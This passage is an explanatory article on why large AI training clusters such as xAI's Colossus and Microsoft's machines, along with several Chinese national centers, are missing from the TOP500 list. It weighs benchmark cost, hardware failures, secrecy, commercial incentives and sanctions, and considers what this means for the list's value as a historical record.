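| Two weeks | $168 million | 4.7% |

But two weeks is a pessimistic assumption. Microsoft, Nvidia and Nebius had all run HPL on H100s by the end of 2023, so the chip was familiar by the time xAI built Colossus. Engineers can also do much of the tuning on a few servers.

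Hardware failures are a more serious problem at this scale. Lockwood explains that one failed node brings down an entire tightly synchronized job. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would run for an average of 30 minutes between interruptions, while an HPL problem that filled their memory would take about 86 minutes. Only about one attempt in 17 would finish, and getting one complete run would take about eight hours on average, plus the time for restarts.

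The owner can avoid most of this by choosing a smaller problem. Half as many equations take an eighth of the operations, so the run might last 12 minutes, and about two-thirds of attempts would finish. The score would be somewhat lower, but Colossus had a large margin over El Capitan.

Money is therefore not a serious obstacle, but delay may be. Two weeks of benchmarking would have made the 19-day wait before training began at Colossus almost three-quarters longer. That would matter much more than a single day's delay to a company trying to catch up with its competitors.

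The time lost to running the benchmark does not fully explain why companies leave their clusters off the list, because they could submit them later, when the chips are less valuable. Colossus has been eligible for five lists since its launch and has appeared on none of them. Microsoft also ran HPL on Eagle in 2023, despite the shortage of H100s. That run took about 7,800 chip-hours, which would cost $39,000 at $5 per chip-hour.

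### Secrecy

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Business Insider that companies stay off the list because they don't want rivals to know what they have. A TOP500 entry names the chip and the network, outsiders can work out the number of chips from the core count, and the score shows how well the chips work together.

Microsoft fits this explanation fairly well. It has never published the number of A100s in the cluster that trained GPT-4. At a supercomputing conference in May 2024, Nidhi Chappell, who ran Azure's AI infrastructure, took a question about "Stargate", then a rumored $100 billion supercomputer. *ISC 2024 Takeaways* (Shah, 2024) reports that she dismissed the rumor but said Microsoft was doing things at a very large scale that she could not "talk about publicly".

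Secrecy is a poor explanation for xAI's absence from the list. The company announced the number of chips in Colossus and let ServeTheHome film the servers, and the site reported that the cluster had more than 110,000 network cards. An HPL score would have given rivals little more useful information, because it measures 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training doesn't need. Meta also published the chip counts of its two clusters and described their networks.

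Secrecy may explain why companies don't submit their largest clusters whole, but it can't explain why most of them submit nothing. A company can submit part of a cluster without revealing how large the rest is, as Microsoft did with Eagle.

### What a high rank is worth

Lockwood thinks an HPL score has lost most of its value even for laboratories. It used to help them convince politicians and other nontechnical funders that they were doing good work, but politicians now understand "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" or "gigawatts", and nobody needs a benchmark to prove either. The same must be true of investors, who can read about computing capacity in a company's prospectus.

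Laboratories also run HPL to test new hardware. Rick Stevens of Argonne said in 2024 that the laboratory used it to stress Aurora, whose GPUs were a new design, until the components could run for long periods without failing (Shah's conference report). At Oak Ridge, one of the targets for Frontier was to reach an exaflop/s. A laboratory that runs HPL anyway only has to submit the result to the TOP500.

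Lockwood writes that the largest commercial operators skip the year-long acceptance tests common at laboratories and work with their suppliers to fix problems as they arise. For an AI company that skips these tests, running HPL is extra work. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, calls it "a distraction" as companies build private clusters.

If companies stay off the list for lack of reward, we would expect them to submit machines when a good rank helps them sell something. The entries largely fit this expectation. Microsoft promoted new Azure machines with A100 chips by citing their four places on the list, as Visual Studio Magazine's *New Azure AI VMs Immediately Claim Top500 Supercomputer Rankings* (2021) reported. When Eagle entered the list two years later, ServeTheHome's *Microsoft Azure Eagle is a Paradigm Shifting Cloud Supercomputer* (2023)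 said that "perhaps the coolest part" was that customers could use it, unlike a national laboratory's machine.

Smaller cloud companies such as Nebius and Core42 have even more to gain. A place on the list is an easy way to show that they can build and run a large cluster, which nobody doubts Amazon can do. National AI operators can claim the fastest machine in their country, as HPE did on behalf of a Canadian customer. Nvidia and HPE also have their own machines on the list, and both sell the hardware. Meta and xAI built their 2024 clusters to train their own models, so they had no customers to impress with a rank.

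Companies' behavior on other benchmarks supports the same explanation. The owners of the largest clusters don't submit results to HPL-MxP either, even though it suits their chips. But CoreWeave, IBM and Nvidia made the effort to run MLPerf, which AI customers pay attention to.

This explanation fits Amazon and Google less well. Both sell computing time to scientists and engineers as well as to AI developers, so a high rank should benefit them, but neither has a machine in the top ten.

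### Machines that do not suit HPL

The chips may be part of the reason. Google's and Amazon's own chips have no rated 64-bit speed, and a B300 cluster would score embarrassingly low for its size and cost.

This can't be the main reason, because companies were already not submitting their clusters when their chips were good at HPL. Each of Meta's two H100 clusters would have ranked near the top of the list in 2024, but Meta submitted neither.

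AI clusters also grow in stages, but that only partly explains their absence from the list. A laboratory normally tests a machine before opening it to all its users, which leaves time for benchmarks. An AI company trains while it is still adding chips, so its cluster may never be both complete and idle. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich said in May 2024 that the company's AI system was "changing every day and every hour", according to Data Center Dynamics. An unfinished machine can still be listed, and the owners of Aurora and JUPITER submitted what was ready. If growth in stages were the only difficulty, the list would have many partial entries like Eagle.

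Some clusters may never work as a single machine. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026), which draws on data from a couple of dozen production training runs, suggests that developers now prefer to train moderately sized models on moderately sized clusters for hours or days, instead of occupying a cluster for months. A company that divides its chips among many such jobs has little reason to make them all solve one set of equations, as the TOP500 benchmark requires.

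Running HPL is also hard on the network. According to John D. Cook's blog, the matrix that HPL works on shrinks during the run. Near the end, the processors have so little left to calculate that their speed depends mostly on how quickly messages travel between them.

Microsoft's Fairwater design is a counterexample. Lockwood describes it as a 450-megawatt system that puts "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs on one network for synchronized training, so Microsoft clearly means it to work as one machine, but hasn't submitted it either. Where a site does consist of separate clusters, its owner can submit one of them, such as a single hall of Colossus.

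### Microsoft after Eagle

Microsoft knew how to run HPL on H100s and had already used the list for advertising, so its failure to submit anything larger than Eagle is especially informative. By May 2024 it was adding the equivalent of five Eagles a month, which together would score 2.8 exaflop/s on HPL, more than twice as much as Frontier, the top system at the time. These chips were spread across the company's fleet, but about 36,000 H100s on one network, the equivalent of two and a half Eagles, would have been enough to take first place.

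Microsoft most likely didn't submit its largest cluster to the TOP500 because it had built the machine for one customer. Eagle consisted of standard servers that Azure rented out, so its score advertised a product. In May 2024, according to Lockwood, the company announced a huge new supercomputer designed to train OpenAI's successor to GPT-4. A high score for that machine would have advertised something other customers couldn't rent.

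A serious attempt at the top of the TOP500 would also have needed the same staff and chips as training, and the staff were busy. Lockwood recalls that nearly every component in clusters of this kind was new, from the GPUs to the network cards, and that they failed in ways nobody had seen before. Specialists had to watch over the training around the clock, and the chips cost money whether or not they were working.

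Microsoft has not confirmed any of this, but it would explain both why the company entered Eagle and why it then lost interest. Neither the price of a benchmark run nor the choice of chips can explain both.

### China's centers and the NCSA

China's national centers have also kept large machines off the list. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, names two whose owners never submitted an official score: OceanLight in Qingdao, with a 64-bit peak of about 1.5 exaflop/s, and Tianhe-3A in Guangzhou, with a peak of 2.05 exaflop/s. Morgan suspects there are several more.

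At the June 2026 conference where LineShine made its debut, James Lin, vice director of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's supercomputing center, showed a slide matching Chinese entries on the TOP500 with institutions on the US government's Entity List. American companies need a license to sell technology to institutions on the Entity List. In Lockwood's words, the United States had turned the TOP500 into "a hitlist". The match gave Chinese centers a good reason to keep quiet, though it doesn't prove that a high rank caused the sanctions, which the US government justified by the centers' military work.

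LineShine's designers risked less by submitting their machine, because they were already cut off from American GPUs and had built one that didn't need them. According to a New York Times report cited by Lockwood, Dongarra heard while visiting China that the machine had no government funding, so its designers felt free to submit it. Lockwood heard instead that they had to fight officials for permission. Both accounts suggest that the Chinese government still discourages its own centers from taking part.

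American companies do not face a penalty like this, and they announce the number of chips and the power supply, leaving out only the benchmark. Secrecy therefore explains OceanLight's absence from the list much better than it explains Colossus's.

The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), at the University of Illinois, refuses on principle to submit its machines to the list. When it opened its Blue Waters supercomputer in 2012, its managers argued that Linpack was a poor measure of sustained performance on real scientific programs. When the NCSA or a Chinese laboratory runs Linpack but withholds the score, as The Next Platform describes, neither the cost of the run nor unsuitable hardware can explain the machine's absence from the list. An AI company may likewise have an unpublished Linpack score.

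The NCSA's refusal also shows that a publicly funded center can survive without a rank. Most laboratories take part because they find it useful, and they could stop if they no longer did.

### The list's remaining value

Jack Dongarra, who created the Linpack benchmark, was one of its earliest critics. In 2002 he called it a weakness that the benchmark was "just one application and one number" (quoted in ITPro). By 2013 he thought its value as a proxy for real-world performance had "become very low" and had created an alternative (Route Fifty, 2013).

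The computer scientist Dan Reed made a broader criticism in February 2026 in *HPC In An AI World*, an essay based on an article he wrote with Dongarra and Dennis Gannon. He calls benchmarks "mirrors, not levers", meaning they record the state of computing but rarely change its direction, and describes the TOP500 as backward-looking.

Lockwood argues that some suppliers design whole product lines to score well on benchmarks, and that many buyers trust the results. If he is right, it is fortunate that AI companies ignore HPL, the 64-bit benchmark used to rank the TOP500. Nvidia could hardly have removed nearly all the 64-bit hardware from the B300 if its biggest customers had cared about their rank.

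HPL can also mislead scientists. Lockwood points out that the B200 has about the same 64-bit speed as the previous generation but reads memory faster. Most scientific programs spend more time waiting for data than calculating, so a B200 system can be much better for science than an H100 system of similar size and still rank below it.

Atchley defends the list by arguing that large machines have real uses. Some scientific jobs on Frontier have exceeded an exaflop/s, and GE used it to simulate turbulence around a jet engine too big for any wind tunnel. These uses are a good argument for Frontier, but they don't show that HPL is the right way to rank it.

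Kathy Yelick, a computer scientist at the University of California, told the 2024 conference that the TOP500 is "an amazing historical record", but that laboratories should not use it to design machines or decide which ones to buy. She said a single benchmark helps when looking back on growth this fast. The list's founders chose Linpack in the early 1990s for a similar reason. It had by far the most published results, while the main alternative could rank at most 40% of the systems they wanted to compare.

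The missing clusters, however, have distorted the list as a historical record. Erich Strohmaier, one of its organizers, told the same conference that growth had been slowing since 2017 and that nobody should expect a machine of ten exaflop/s by 2030. At Eagle's performance per GPU, 256,000 H100s would reach that speed, and Colossus would already have scored about 7.8 exaflop/s in March 2025 if its halls could have worked together.

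With that one entry, the top score would have risen sevenfold between June 2022 and June 2025, instead of by 58%. So the recent slowdown at the top is partly a result of who takes part. Strohmaier acknowledged in November 2025 that growth had slowed "tremendously" and that the organizers had no proof of the reason.

The list works better as a record of machines for scientific simulation. Lin argued that LineShine's entry restored its credibility, and Lockwood agrees as long as people read it as a ranking of simulation machines. Morgan would narrow it further, and when he analyzes each new edition he leaves out the many systems at cloud and telecommunications companies, mainly in China, because they "are not doing real HPC [high-performance computing] work."

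Strohmaier would like the opposite. He said in 2024 that "there is a huge market out there, which we are not covering", and called for reliable AI benchmarks that the industry would help develop. The decision will soon pass to SIGHPC, whose governing group for the list will include representatives from the United States, Europe, Japan and the Middle East but none from China.

A better benchmark would remove the technical objections to taking part, but experience with HPL-MxP suggests this will not be enough. Companies are more likely to enter if their customers start asking for the results.
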